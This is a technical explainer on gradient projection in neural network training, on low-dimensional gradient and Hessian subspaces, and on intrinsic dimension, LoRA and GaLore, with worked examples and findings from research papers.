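# Low-dimensional gradient subspaces and projecting updates to limit side effects

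## What projecting an update does

Gradient projection is a method for training a neural network on something new while limiting the effect on what it already does. Training adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers it uses to compute outputs from inputs, in small steps. Because the same weights serve many behaviours, a step that improves one behaviour usually changes others. Gradient projection estimates which directions of weight change would disturb the behaviour worth keeping, and removes the part of each step that lies along them. There are often far fewer of these directions than weights, so the network can still learn by changing its weights in other directions.

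Much of the work on projection comes from continual learning, the study of models that learn a sequence of tasks with little or no access to data from the earlier ones. Under ordinary training, a network quickly loses most of what it learned before (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023, *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*). Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually measure it using the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model does on a set of examples. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2023) defines forgetting as the present loss on an old task minus the loss when training on that task ended. The difference can be negative, because learning a new task sometimes helps with an old one. *Muon-OGD* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's central trade-off as one between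 stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (learning new tasks).

Unlearning has the opposite aim, which is to remove the influence of particular examples, called the forget data, from a trained model without changing the rest of its behaviour. Both problems need retained data, meaning examples that represent the behaviour to be kept.

A side effect here is any change in behaviour outside the purpose of the update. A well-known example from safety training is the "alignment tax", a loss of general ability after a model learns to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety examples. Its score on StrongReject, a test of refusals, rose from 44.83 to 90.48. But its score fell from 3.33 to 0.79 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and from 64.33 to 57.30 on IFEval,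 a test of instruction following.

### Terms

Let θ be the list of all the weights and L(θ) the loss. The gradient g = ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent changes the weights in the opposite direction, by Δθ = −ηg, where the learning rate η scales the step.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so (3,1)·(1,1) = 4. Two vectors are perpendicular, or orthogonal, when their dot product is zero. A subspace is the set of all vectors made by adding multiples of some chosen directions, such as a line or plane through the origin in ordinary space. Here, a basis is a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that spans the subspace, written as the columns of a matrix U. The rank is the number of independent directions.

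A projector is a matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying in a given subspace. The projector for the subspace with basis U is UUᵀ. Multiplying g by Uᵀ takes its dot product with each basis vector, and multiplying the result by U adds up the basis vectors weighted by those dot products. The projector for the orthogonal complement, which holds every direction perpendicular to the whole subspace, is I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The two projectors split g into perpendicular parts that add up to g. The energy of g in a subspace is the share of its squared length that lies there.

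Each layer of a network multiplies its input, a vector of numbers called an activation, by a weight matrix W. The singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ. In each term, vₖ is a direction in the input, uₖ is the corresponding direction in the output, and the singular value σₖ is the strength of the link between them (Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues, 2026, *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*).

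Two more matrices describe sensitivity. The Hessian H holds the second derivatives of the loss, and for a unit direction v, vᵀHv is the curvature of the loss along v. The Fisher matrix is the average of ∇log p (∇log p)ᵀ, where p is the probability the model gives to an answer drawn from its own predictions. It measures how strongly those predictions respond to each direction of weight change. Replacing the model's own answers with the training labels gives the "empirical Fisher", which does not generally capture curvature, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) show in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*.

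### The first-order guarantee

Let f(x;θ) be one output of the model on a retained input x, such as the score it gives to one possible answer. For a small change in the weights,

f(x; θ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ)·Δθ.

The change in the output is roughly the dot product of the output's gradient and the update. This approximation replaces a curve with its tangent. If the gradient and the update are perpendicular, their dot product is zero, so the output doesn't change to first order.

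Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, turned this into a training rule. Moving along ∇f changes a prediction fastest, and moving perpendicular to it changes the prediction least. Their method collects such gradients for examples from earlier tasks, and U becomes a basis for everything those gradients span, the protected subspace. (How to choose the examples and compute U well is a problem of its own.) An update perpendicular to every column of U is then perpendicular to every collected gradient, and the projected step is

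Δθ = −η(I − UUᵀ)g.

Of all the directions perpendicular to the protected subspace, the projected step lowers the new-task loss fastest. The new-task gradient g is the sum of g∥, which lies inside the protected subspace, and g⊥, which is perpendicular to it. Any permitted unit direction v is perpendicular to g∥, so the slope of the new-task loss along v is g·v = g⊥·v. This slope is lowest when v points opposite to g⊥, which is the direction of the projected step. Sun and colleagues state this result as a proposition about directions that leave the chosen reference losses unchanged to first order. They add that the result is local and covers only those losses, so it does not guarantee that other abilities are preserved.

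To first order, the projected step also never increases the new task's loss, because the predicted change is −η‖g⊥‖², which is zero or negative. If g lies wholly inside the protected subspace, the projected gradient is zero, and Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) describe taking no step as the compatible outcome in *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents*. Projection changes the optimizer's path but not the loss function, so, as Hess and colleagues stress, the valleys and minima stay where they were.

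Which direction is steepest depends on how the size of Δθ is measured, here by its Euclidean length. Lu and colleagues derive the projected gradient as the update that minimises g·Δθ plus a penalty on squared length, subject to perpendicularity. They then replace the penalty with a limit on the update's largest singular value, the measure implicit in Muon, an optimizer that equalises the singular values of each matrix update. This version has no simple formula and requires a short iterative calculation. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) similarly replaces the Euclidean measure with one based on the Fisher matrix, on the ground that Euclidean perpendicularity does not account for a step's effect on the model's output distribution.

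### A worked example

Take a model with two weights whose output is θ·x. The retained input is (1,1), so the gradient of the retained output is also (1,1). The new task has gradient g = (3,1), and the learning rate is 0.1.

The plain step is −0.1 × (3,1) = (−0.3, −0.1). It changes the retained output by (−0.3, −0.1)·(1,1) = −0.4. To first order, it lowers the loss on the new task by 0.1 × (3,1)·(3,1) = 1.0.

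The protected subspace is the line through (1,1). The projection of (3,1) onto this line is (2,2), and subtracting it leaves (1,−1). The projected step is therefore (−0.1, 0.1), which changes the retained output by −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. First-order progress on the new task is now 0.1 × (3,1)·(1,−1) = 0.2.

In this model, protection is exact for every multiple of (1,1), but not for other inputs. The gradient of the output is constant in linear regression, as *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) notes in its derivation of the method, so the function and its tangent coincide. The output for the unprotected input (1,2) still shifts by 0.1, compared with −0.5 under the plain step. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved a similar result for networks: Orthogonal Gradient Descent is robust to forgetting in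 the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation of very wide networks in which output gradients barely change during training.

Protection also slows learning on the new task, because the tasks overlap. The component of g along the protected line accounts for 8 of the 10 units of g's squared length, an energy of 80 percent, so at a fixed learning rate the projected step loses 80 percent of its first-order progress. Projection would leave a new-task gradient of (1,−1) unchanged and reduce one of (2,2) to zero.

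Projection can slow learning or stop it entirely, depending on how many directions remain unprotected. Suppose the new gradient comes from one example with input (3,1), whose prediction is too high by 1, under a loss of half the squared error. The plain step corrects the prediction at once. The projected step reduces the error to 0.8, and each further step removes a fifth of what is left, so after ten steps the error is about 0.11 and the retained output has not changed. The model can fit both examples, but it does so more slowly, and its weights travel a distance of about 0.71, compared with about 0.32 by the shortest unprotected route. If (1,2) is added to the retained inputs, learning stops because no direction in two dimensions is perpendicular to both (1,1) and (1,2). Larger networks have far more unprotected directions, but Hess and colleagues report that each protected task still leaves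 a smaller subspace for the next, and that the methods work poorly or fail when the inputs of different tasks overlap heavily. Requiring updates to be strictly perpendicular also rules out changes that would have improved the old task.

### What the tangent leaves out

The starting loss in that example is only 0.5, so the plain step cannot reduce it by 1.0. It reduces the loss by 0.5, and curvature accounts for the difference. In a real network, curvature also affects the retained outputs through the second-order term ½ΔθᵀKΔθ, where K is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. Projection cancels the first-order term but leaves this remainder. Halving the step cuts the remainder to a quarter, which fits the observation by Farajtabar and colleagues that large learning rates degrade their method. Over many steps the remainders can add up. Leakage here means change in protected behaviour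 that survives projection, and the remainder is one source of it.

It also matters whether the projection uses gradients of the loss or of the model's output. By the chain rule, the gradient of an example's loss is the output gradient multiplied by a term that shrinks as the error shrinks. Once a model fits an old example well, the loss gradient is close to zero and is a poor guide to what needs protecting. Farajtabar and colleagues used output gradients for this reason. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared actual forgetting with first- and second-order estimates of it while networks trained on a second task. The first-order estimate captured little of the rise in the old task's loss and sometimes predicted an improvement, whereas the second-order estimate tracked the rise, especially early on.

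Projecting out output gradients also prevents much of this second-order damage. For squared error and a close fit, the Hessian of the old loss is approximately the sum of ∇f(∇f)ᵀ over the old examples. The quadratic term ½ΔθᵀHΔθ is then half the sum of the squares of ∇f·Δθ, and projection makes each ∇f·Δθ zero. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove a general version of this result for updates that satisfy the constraint on all old examples, assuming that training on each old task ended near a minimum. To conclude that forgetting itself is zero, they also need to assume that the solutions of successive tasks lie close together, and they remark that researchers often leave this assumption unchecked.

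Loss gradients remain useful when the retained loss is not at a minimum, and Sun and colleagues use them to protect a language model's general abilities. Zheng, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Past, Future, All at Once* that the loss on a single example stays constant to first order if and only if the dot product between its gradient and the update is zero. Holding every layer's output fixed is also sufficient, but stricter than necessary. Their method leaves training unconstrained and projects the finished weight change afterwards. Gradients measured at the starting weights may no longer be accurate after a large change, so the method moves in shorter stages and remeasures them along the way.

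### Projecting onto a subspace and projecting out of it

A second family of methods is described in similar terms but does nearly the reverse. *GaLore* (Zhao et al., 2024) projects gradients onto a small subspace to save memory. Optimizers such as Adam store two running averages for every weight, or 2mn numbers for an m × n matrix. GaLore finds the top r singular directions of the gradient, keeps the running averages only in that subspace, and maps each update back to full size. According to *GaLore 2* (2025), this reduces storage to 2nr numbers, plus mr for the projection matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 128, the total falls from about 33.6 million numbers to about 1.6 million.

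GaLore also differs from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrix and trains a small low-rank addition to it. GaLore still updates the full matrix, as *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) emphasizes. It also scales well. *From $O(mn)$ to $O(r^2)$* (2026) cites the use of GaLore 2 to pre-train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 500 billion tokens. However, discarding the rest of the gradient can prevent convergence, and *Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection* (2025) gives a linear regression on which GaLore with Muon fails to converge.

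Projecting an update onto a subspace does not protect old behaviour. It replaces the gradient g with UUᵀg, which keeps only a few directions. Projecting out of the subspace uses (I − UUᵀ)g instead, which keeps all the other directions but requires extra memory to store U. In the worked example, projecting (3,1) onto the line through (1,1) gives (2,2). A step along (2,2) keeps 80 percent of the first-order progress on the new task and changes the retained output by −0.4, the same change as without projection.

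## How much of the gradient lies in a few directions

Projection is practical only if a few directions matter much more than the rest. The best-known evidence that this is so comes from image classifiers, where most of the gradient's squared length lies in about as many directions as there are classes. Later experiments confirmed that measurement but also found that training makes almost no lasting progress along those directions.

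### Gradients and the sharpest directions

The directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian H, which are directions v that H only rescales, so that Hv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along v. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), Sagun, Bottou and LeCun computed the eigenvalues for small networks before and after training. Most were in a bulk near zero, and a few were positive and much larger. The large eigenvalues depended on the data, while the bulk depended on the architecture. According to *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), this early work also found that the number of large eigenvalues often equals the number of classes, though only in networks with thousands of weights.

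Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies along the large-eigenvalue directions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. Both datasets have ten classes. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

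For a task with k classes, Gur-Ari and colleagues took the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Their span is the dominant subspace, and its orthogonal complement is the bulk subspace. If g_top is the projection of the gradient g onto the dominant subspace, the energy there is

f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖².

This fraction started low and rose to nearly 1 early in training. Although the networks trained on small batches, the measurement used the gradient and Hessian of the whole training set, so the high values are not just the result of sampling error in one batch.

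Eigenvectors take a lot of computation, so for a wider range of cases they used a quantity that is easier to compute, the overlap gᵀHg / (‖g‖‖Hg‖), which is the cosine of the angle between g and Hg. Its average over the last 1,000 training steps ranged from 0.86 for networks trained on random labels to 0.99 for a regression on a noisy sine curve. It was 0.89 for a convolutional network trained with Adam and 0.96 for a classifier with no hidden layers. If the bulk had exactly zero curvature, gᵀHg would involve only g_top and could not exceed ‖g_top‖‖Hg‖. The energy would then be at least the square of the overlap, or 74 percent for an overlap of 0.86 and 98 percent for 0.99. These figures are approximate because the bulk eigenvalues are small but not zero.

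The dominant subspace also changed slowly. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how much of the squared length of its eigenvectors late in training lay in the dominant subspace of an earlier step. From about step 100 onward, much of the ten-dimensional subspace persisted over long stretches of training, even when individual eigenvectors rotated within it. The subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly. When they varied the number of eigenvectors, stability was roughly constant up to nine and declined from ten onward, which suggests that the stable subspace has closer to k − 1 dimensions than k. Relabelling the MNIST digits as odd or even left only two large eigenvalues, so the number of large eigenvalues depends on how many classes the network has to separate, even though the images still showed ten different digits.

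A toy model shows how this structure can arise. Two classes of d-dimensional inputs come from two Gaussian clusters, and a linear classifier has one weight vector per class, θ₁ and θ₂, for a total of 2d weights. If the clusters have no spread, the training set is just two points, μ₁ and μ₂, and the loss depends on the weights only through two numbers, (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₂. Moving the weights along any of 2d − 2 independent directions changes neither number, so the loss is flat along those directions and the gradient lies entirely in the other two. In simulations with d = 1,000 and a little spread, the bulk had small non-zero eigenvalues, but the gradient still moved into the dominant subspace.

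Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred from these results that learning may take place mostly in a small, slowly changing subspace. To first order, a gradient step lowers the loss by η‖g‖², so a step along g_top should lower it by nearly as much. They cautioned that repeated steps along g_top might alter the Hessian or make the subspace less stable, and they left the experiment for later work. Their toy model was not enough to test the idea, because its bulk is exactly flat and there is nothing to learn there. In a real network the bulk has small slopes, which can matter over thousands of steps.

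### Training on one part of the gradient

In *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR10 images, and a small transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They measured alignment as ‖g_top‖/‖g‖, without squaring, and waited until its running average passed 0.95, which corresponds to an energy of about 90 percent. They then compared ordinary SGD with two projected versions. One kept only the dominant part of each step, UUᵀg, where U is a basis for the current dominant subspace. The other kept only the bulk part, (I − UUᵀ)g.

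When Song and colleagues kept only the dominant part of each update, the training loss stopped falling, even though the networks still had much to learn. Training accuracy at the switch was about 53 percent for the convolutional network and about 69 percent for the transformer. When they kept only the bulk part, the loss fell as effectively as under ordinary SGD, although the projection discarded most of every step. They therefore call the gradient's alignment with the dominant directions "spurious."

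Earlier work had suggested the same thing. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) argued that a coupling between stochastic gradients and the large eigenvalues prevents progress in those directions. Lowell (2022) measured the effect directly in *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape*, under the heading "Learning Occurs in the Bulk, Not the Top". Lowell trained the image networks AlexNet and VGG-16 on CIFAR10 using full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from the whole training set. At intervals, Lowell took one trial step along the dominant part of the gradient and another along the bulk part, and recomputed the loss for each. For VGG-16 at a learning rate of 0.001, the dominant step raised the loss by 0.0208 on average, and the bulk step lowered it by 0.0072.

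Lowell's results were less clear at very small learning rates. For AlexNet at a learning rate of 0.0001, the dominant step lowered the loss by 0.0012 on average and the bulk step by 0.0001. But the change from the dominant step had a standard deviation of 0.0043, and the step sometimes raised the loss. A single step also cannot show whether a gain lasts, so the longer runs by Song and colleagues are stronger evidence on that point.

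The dominant directions do help reduce the loss at the very start of training. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, repeated the switch at many points while training on 5,000 MNIST images. When they switched to dominant-only updates at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50 and then levelled off. Bulk-only training was slower than dominant-only training during this early phase.

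### How noise produces the alignment

Song and colleagues trace the alignment mainly to the randomness of SGD. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent with the same small learning rate, the alignment quickly fell to nearly zero, and it returned as soon as they switched back. Yet the two methods followed nearly the same path through the space of weights.

A loss with two weights, x and y, reproduces this behaviour:

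L = ½(1000x² + y²).

The gradient is (1000x, y), and the curvature is 1,000 along x and 1 along y. The surface is a narrow valley with steep walls along x and a floor that slopes gently along y towards the minimum at the origin. The x axis is the dominant subspace and the y axis is the bulk. Training starts at (1,1) with a learning rate of 0.0001.

Under full-batch gradient descent, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999. At the start the gradient is (1000, 1), almost entirely along x. After 100 steps, x has shrunk to about 0.00003 while y is still 0.99, so the gradient is about (0.03, 0.99). The dominant direction, x, now accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the gradient's squared length. The alignment disappears because x quickly approaches its minimum, leaving only the slow descent along y.

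To introduce noise, Song and colleagues split the loss into two parts, L + 100xy and L − 100xy, which average to L. SGD picks one at random for each step. The updates become

x → 0.9x ∓ 0.01y,  y → 0.9999y ∓ 0.01x,

with both signs negative for the first part and positive for the second. Each step still removes a tenth of x, but it also moves x by 0.01y in a random direction. The shrinking removes 19 percent of the average x² at each step, and the random movement adds 0.0001y². The two balance when x is typically about 0.023y.

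This displacement is small, so the SGD path stays close to the full-batch path, but the steepness of the wall multiplies it by 1,000 in the gradient. The full gradient is then about 23y in the x direction and y in the y direction, which puts 99.8 percent of its energy in the dominant subspace. Because the noise moves the weights slightly up the wall, the alignment appears even in a gradient computed from the whole training set, as in the measurements by Gur-Ari and colleagues.

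The large x component of the gradient brings no progress on average. To first order, each step lowers the loss by about 0.053y² through its x component and by only 0.0001y² through its y component. However, random movement and curvature together raise the x term by the same 0.053y², which cancels the decrease through x. Almost nothing offsets the decrease through y, so it accumulates from step to step.

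Dominant-only training freezes y, so the average loss stays at about 0.76y₀², where y₀ is the value of y at the switch. After 10,000 further steps, ordinary SGD lowers the loss to about 0.10y₀². Bulk-only training reaches about 0.33y₀² on average, because it freezes x at its displacement at the switch. The two-weight model thus accounts well for the dominant-only stall, but not fully for the finding that bulk-only training in real networks works as well as SGD.

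Alignment can also arise without noise if the steps are large. Full-batch descent multiplies x by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the curvature. At η = 2/λ, or 0.002 in this example, the factor is −1, so the weight jumps between the valley's walls without getting closer to the floor, and the gradient keeps pointing across the valley. Under full-batch training with a large learning rate, a network's largest eigenvalue, known as its sharpness, tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there, a regime called the edge of stability. Song and colleagues also found strong alignment in this regime, and dominant-only training again stalled while bulk-only training worked. Lowell found that k − 1 eigenvectors reach the threshold together, which matches the break that Gur-Ari and colleagues saw in the stability of the dominant subspace.

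Most large models are trained with momentum or adaptive methods such as Adam, whose updates do not simply follow the gradient. Song and colleagues calculated an effective learning rate for the gradient's component in each subspace, meaning how far the update moves along that component relative to the component's size. For plain full-batch gradient descent on SST2, it was 0.01 in both subspaces. For Adam with momentum, it averaged 0.0004 in the dominant subspace and 2.66 in the bulk over the first 1,000 steps. An update can therefore lie mostly in the bulk even when the gradient does not.

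### Step size and stability

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out how step size affects alignment for quadratic losses with many weights. When alignment is low, a step below a critical size reduces it further on average, and a larger step increases it. When alignment is very high, it falls on average whatever the step size. With a constant step size and a distant starting point, alignment therefore first drops, then settles at a high level.

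Deng and colleagues also proved that, when the dominant curvature is much larger than the bulk curvature, there is a range of step sizes for which a dominant-only step raises the expected loss and a bulk-only step lowers it. In the two-weight example, once x has reached its typical size, this range runs from 0.0001 to about 0.3. At 0.0001, the dominant step leaves the expected loss unchanged, as calculated above.

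There is not yet a single theoretical explanation for alignment. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) proves that SGD aligns with the large-eigenvalue directions in some simple classification models. Song and colleagues point out that gradient descent with small steps also aligns in those models, but not in their own networks.

The dominant part of the gradient still helps keep training stable. Zakarin and Singh trained networks from the first step with bulk-only updates, which remove the dominant directions. With a convolutional network on CIFAR10, a learning rate of 0.001 and ten directions removed, test accuracy was 42.43 percent, against 41.98 percent for SGD. At a learning rate of 0.01 with five directions removed, bulk-only training reached 34.61 percent and SGD reached 54.83 percent. In separate runs on MNIST, sharpness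 levelled off under SGD but kept growing under bulk-only training, which can then diverge at larger learning rates. When they scaled the two parts separately, a larger bulk part gave lower training loss, but the best test accuracy came from settings that gave more weight to the dominant part.

Two further papers explain how movement in the dominant subspace limits sharpness. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* derives a correction from the average effect of noise in those directions. Adding this correction to full-batch gradient descent makes sharpness evolve more like it does under SGD. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a formula for how far below 2/η sharpness stays because of noise along the top eigenvector, where η is the learning rate. This gap grows with η and the variance of the noise, so smaller batches lead to flatter solutions.

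In *BSFA* (2025), Zhou, Wang and colleagues scaled the dominant and bulk parts of each update separately while training a two-layer transformer on SST2. Enlarging the dominant part caused more spikes in the loss but barely changed the overall training speed. Tripling the bulk part made training much faster, whereas tripling the whole update made training diverge.

The same pattern appears in distributed training. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) had four workers each take five steps on their own data before averaging their weights. Training stalled when it used only the dominant part of the averaged update, but it closely tracked the normal run when it used only the bulk part.

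Training in a small subspace is still possible. In *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, AliAhmad and Shukla (2026) trained small networks to solve differential equations, restricting each update to a subspace of Hessian eigenvectors. They recomputed the subspace at every step, choosing eigenvectors by how much of the current gradient they carried, regardless of curvature. On a wave equation, with 1,981 weights and a search for a suitable step length at each iteration, the restricted run reached a relative error of 0.1807 when the subspace held 95 percent of the gradient's energy and 0.1665 at 99 percent, compared with 0.1565 for unrestricted training.

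The chosen eigenvectors included some with the largest eigenvalues and some with eigenvalues near zero. But with a fixed step size, the selection shrank to the top eigenvector after a spike in the loss around iteration 5,000, and the restricted run then made little progress. Each setting had only one run, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the result suggests that a small subspace can support training if it includes the flat directions where progress occurs and the step size keeps the weights from oscillating along the steep ones.

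### From classifiers to language models

The rule that the dominant subspace has one dimension per class does not carry over directly to language models. A language model chooses its next token from a vocabulary of many thousands, but Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that only the largest few tens of its Hessian eigenvalues stand out. Researchers therefore can't set k, the dimension of the dominant subspace, from a number of classes and have to measure or choose it.

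Gradients do align with the top Hessian eigenvectors in small language models. In *AMUSE*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter Llama model with Muon and took the top 30 Hessian eigenvectors as the dominant subspace. After 4,000 steps, the gradient's projection onto this subspace had 0.76 of the full gradient's length, or about 58 percent of its energy (squared length). For Muon's update, the length ratio was about 0.01 throughout training, or roughly 0.01 percent of the energy. The gradient and the Hessian were computed on the same batch of 256 sequences, so the alignment may partly reflect features of that batch.

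Another measurement by Kim and colleagues fits the noise explanation. Their optimizer, AMUSE, computes gradients at points increasingly close to a running average of past weights. Averaging cancels much of the back-and-forth movement across the valley, so the dominant part of the gradient should shrink. Its length relative to the whole gradient fell from 0.79 at 2,000 steps to 0.31 at 16,000, so its share of the squared length fell from about 62 to 10 percent.

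The practical evidence is more indirect. Zhou and colleagues pretrained LLaMA models with 72 million and 134 million parameters, reducing the dominant part of each update and enlarging the bulk part. Training was about twice as fast as with a standard version of Adam. To save computation, they estimated the dominant subspace from past updates rather than from the Hessian. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) gives some support for such shortcuts. In a 120-million-parameter LLaMA model, the leading directions of each weight matrix's gradient covered much of the corresponding Hessian subspace.

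The loss may have a different geometry in much larger models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on short passages of text. It found very large negative eigenvalues, which mark directions where the loss curves sharply downward, rather than upward like the walls of a valley. The estimate is a rough guide because it used only ten iterations of the numerical method and one dataset.

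These results make it likely that gradient energy is also a poor guide to useful directions in language models, but a direct test is missing. The dominant-only and bulk-only training runs described here used small classifiers, and the language-model training experiments covered only pretraining. Fine-tuning gradients may have a different structure, because fine-tuning starts from weights that already fit much of the data and often uses a new loss.

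### Retained data determines what to protect

The Hessians in these experiments are of the loss the network is currently being trained on, and their top eigenvectors are the directions in which that loss curves most. The directions to protect come from the retained data. If the retained loss is squared error and the network fits the retained data closely, the top eigenvectors of that loss's Hessian can supply them, but the Hessian of the new loss has no such connection to the old behaviour.

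Suppose the new task has the two-weight loss above, with nearly all of its gradient along x. If a retained output depends only on y, removing the x component from each update does not protect it. Removing the y component protects it completely but stops descent along the valley floor, even though this discards only 0.2 percent of the gradient's energy. If the retained output depends only on x, protecting it requires removing the x component, which holds 99.8 percent of the energy, but descent along the valley floor continues almost unchanged.

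The share of gradient energy that a projection removes can therefore be a poor measure of how much learning is lost over a whole run. A better test is to compare the new-task loss after the same number of training steps with and without the projection. The findings on sharpness also suggest watching for instability when the protected subspace overlaps the new task's dominant subspace, and lowering the learning rate if the loss starts to spike.

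Steps along the steep directions of the loss mostly cancel out over many updates, while small steps along the flatter directions add up. The directions that contain most of the gradient at a given step may therefore contribute little to the total change in the weights.

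## How few directions weight changes need

The claim that training is low-dimensional can mean that training can succeed inside a small subspace chosen beforehand, that ordinary training stays in a small subspace without being constrained to, or that different tasks share a small subspace. The first claim has the strongest evidence, but we can learn the least about side effects from it.

### Training inside a random subspace

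Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, tested how small the subspace could be. For a network with D weights, they wrote

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ holds the starting weights, P is a D × d matrix of random unit columns, and z is a list of d numbers. P and θ₀ stay fixed, and training adjusts only z, which starts at zero. They repeated the training with larger and larger d until the network reached 90 percent of the performance of an ordinarily trained one. That value of d is the intrinsic dimension.

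Their toy problem shows why this can work. It has 1,000 weights, and the loss is zero when the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional plane of solutions, which a random ten-dimensional subspace almost certainly intersects. Intrinsic dimension therefore measures how plentiful the solutions are and does not identify particular directions that matter.

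| Training data | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, random labels | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR10 | fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR10 | convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet (large photograph set) | convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

Among 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. The intrinsic dimension depends heavily on the 90 percent threshold, though. Li and colleagues found that fully matching a well-tuned network could take nearly as many dimensions as the network has weights.

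*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained language models, adding a learned scale for each layer. RoBERTa-Large, with about 355 million weights, needed 207 dimensions for MRPC, a set of about 3,700 sentence pairs labelled as paraphrases or not. It needed 774 for QQP, a similar set of 363,000 question pairs. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP. These are yes-or-no tasks, so guessing gets a model much of the way to the threshold. The intrinsic dimension also fell as pretraining went on, so it depends on what the starting weights encode as well as the task.

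Restricting training to a random subspace can slow it down. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that ten random dimensions were enough to match the full network's final loss, but training took longer to converge.

### LoRA and GaLore

LoRA lets training choose the directions of the addition it makes to a frozen d × k weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA,

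where B is d × r and A is r × k. The addition has rank at most r and takes r(d + k) numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4 percent. Strictly speaking, the possible additions do not form a subspace, because the sum of two rank-8 matrices can have rank 16.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds the addition to each weight matrix W from W's top singular directions and a few fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the multipliers of those random matrices, and many weight matrices can share the same multipliers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the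 group's average. Across six mathematics tests, the average score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 for full fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, did much worse at this size. With 13 trained numbers, it reached 83 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while reinforcement learning reached 91 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already know enough to solve the problems and only need to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. All the tests were in mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models.

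GaLore's projection restricts each step but not the total change. It works well when a few directions dominate the gradient. *Optimal Low-Rank Stochastic Gradient Estimation for LLM Training* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the gradient of a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has only about ten dominant directions.

GaLore chooses new directions from time to time. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization*, write the general form of such methods as

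Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ + PₖBₖ,

where Pₖ is the basis for stage k and Bₖ holds the coefficients learned in that stage. If each stage adds a change of rank 128, then 32 stages with different bases can together produce a full-rank change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. A LoRA addition of rank 128 keeps that rank however long training lasts.

### Where ordinary training moves the weights

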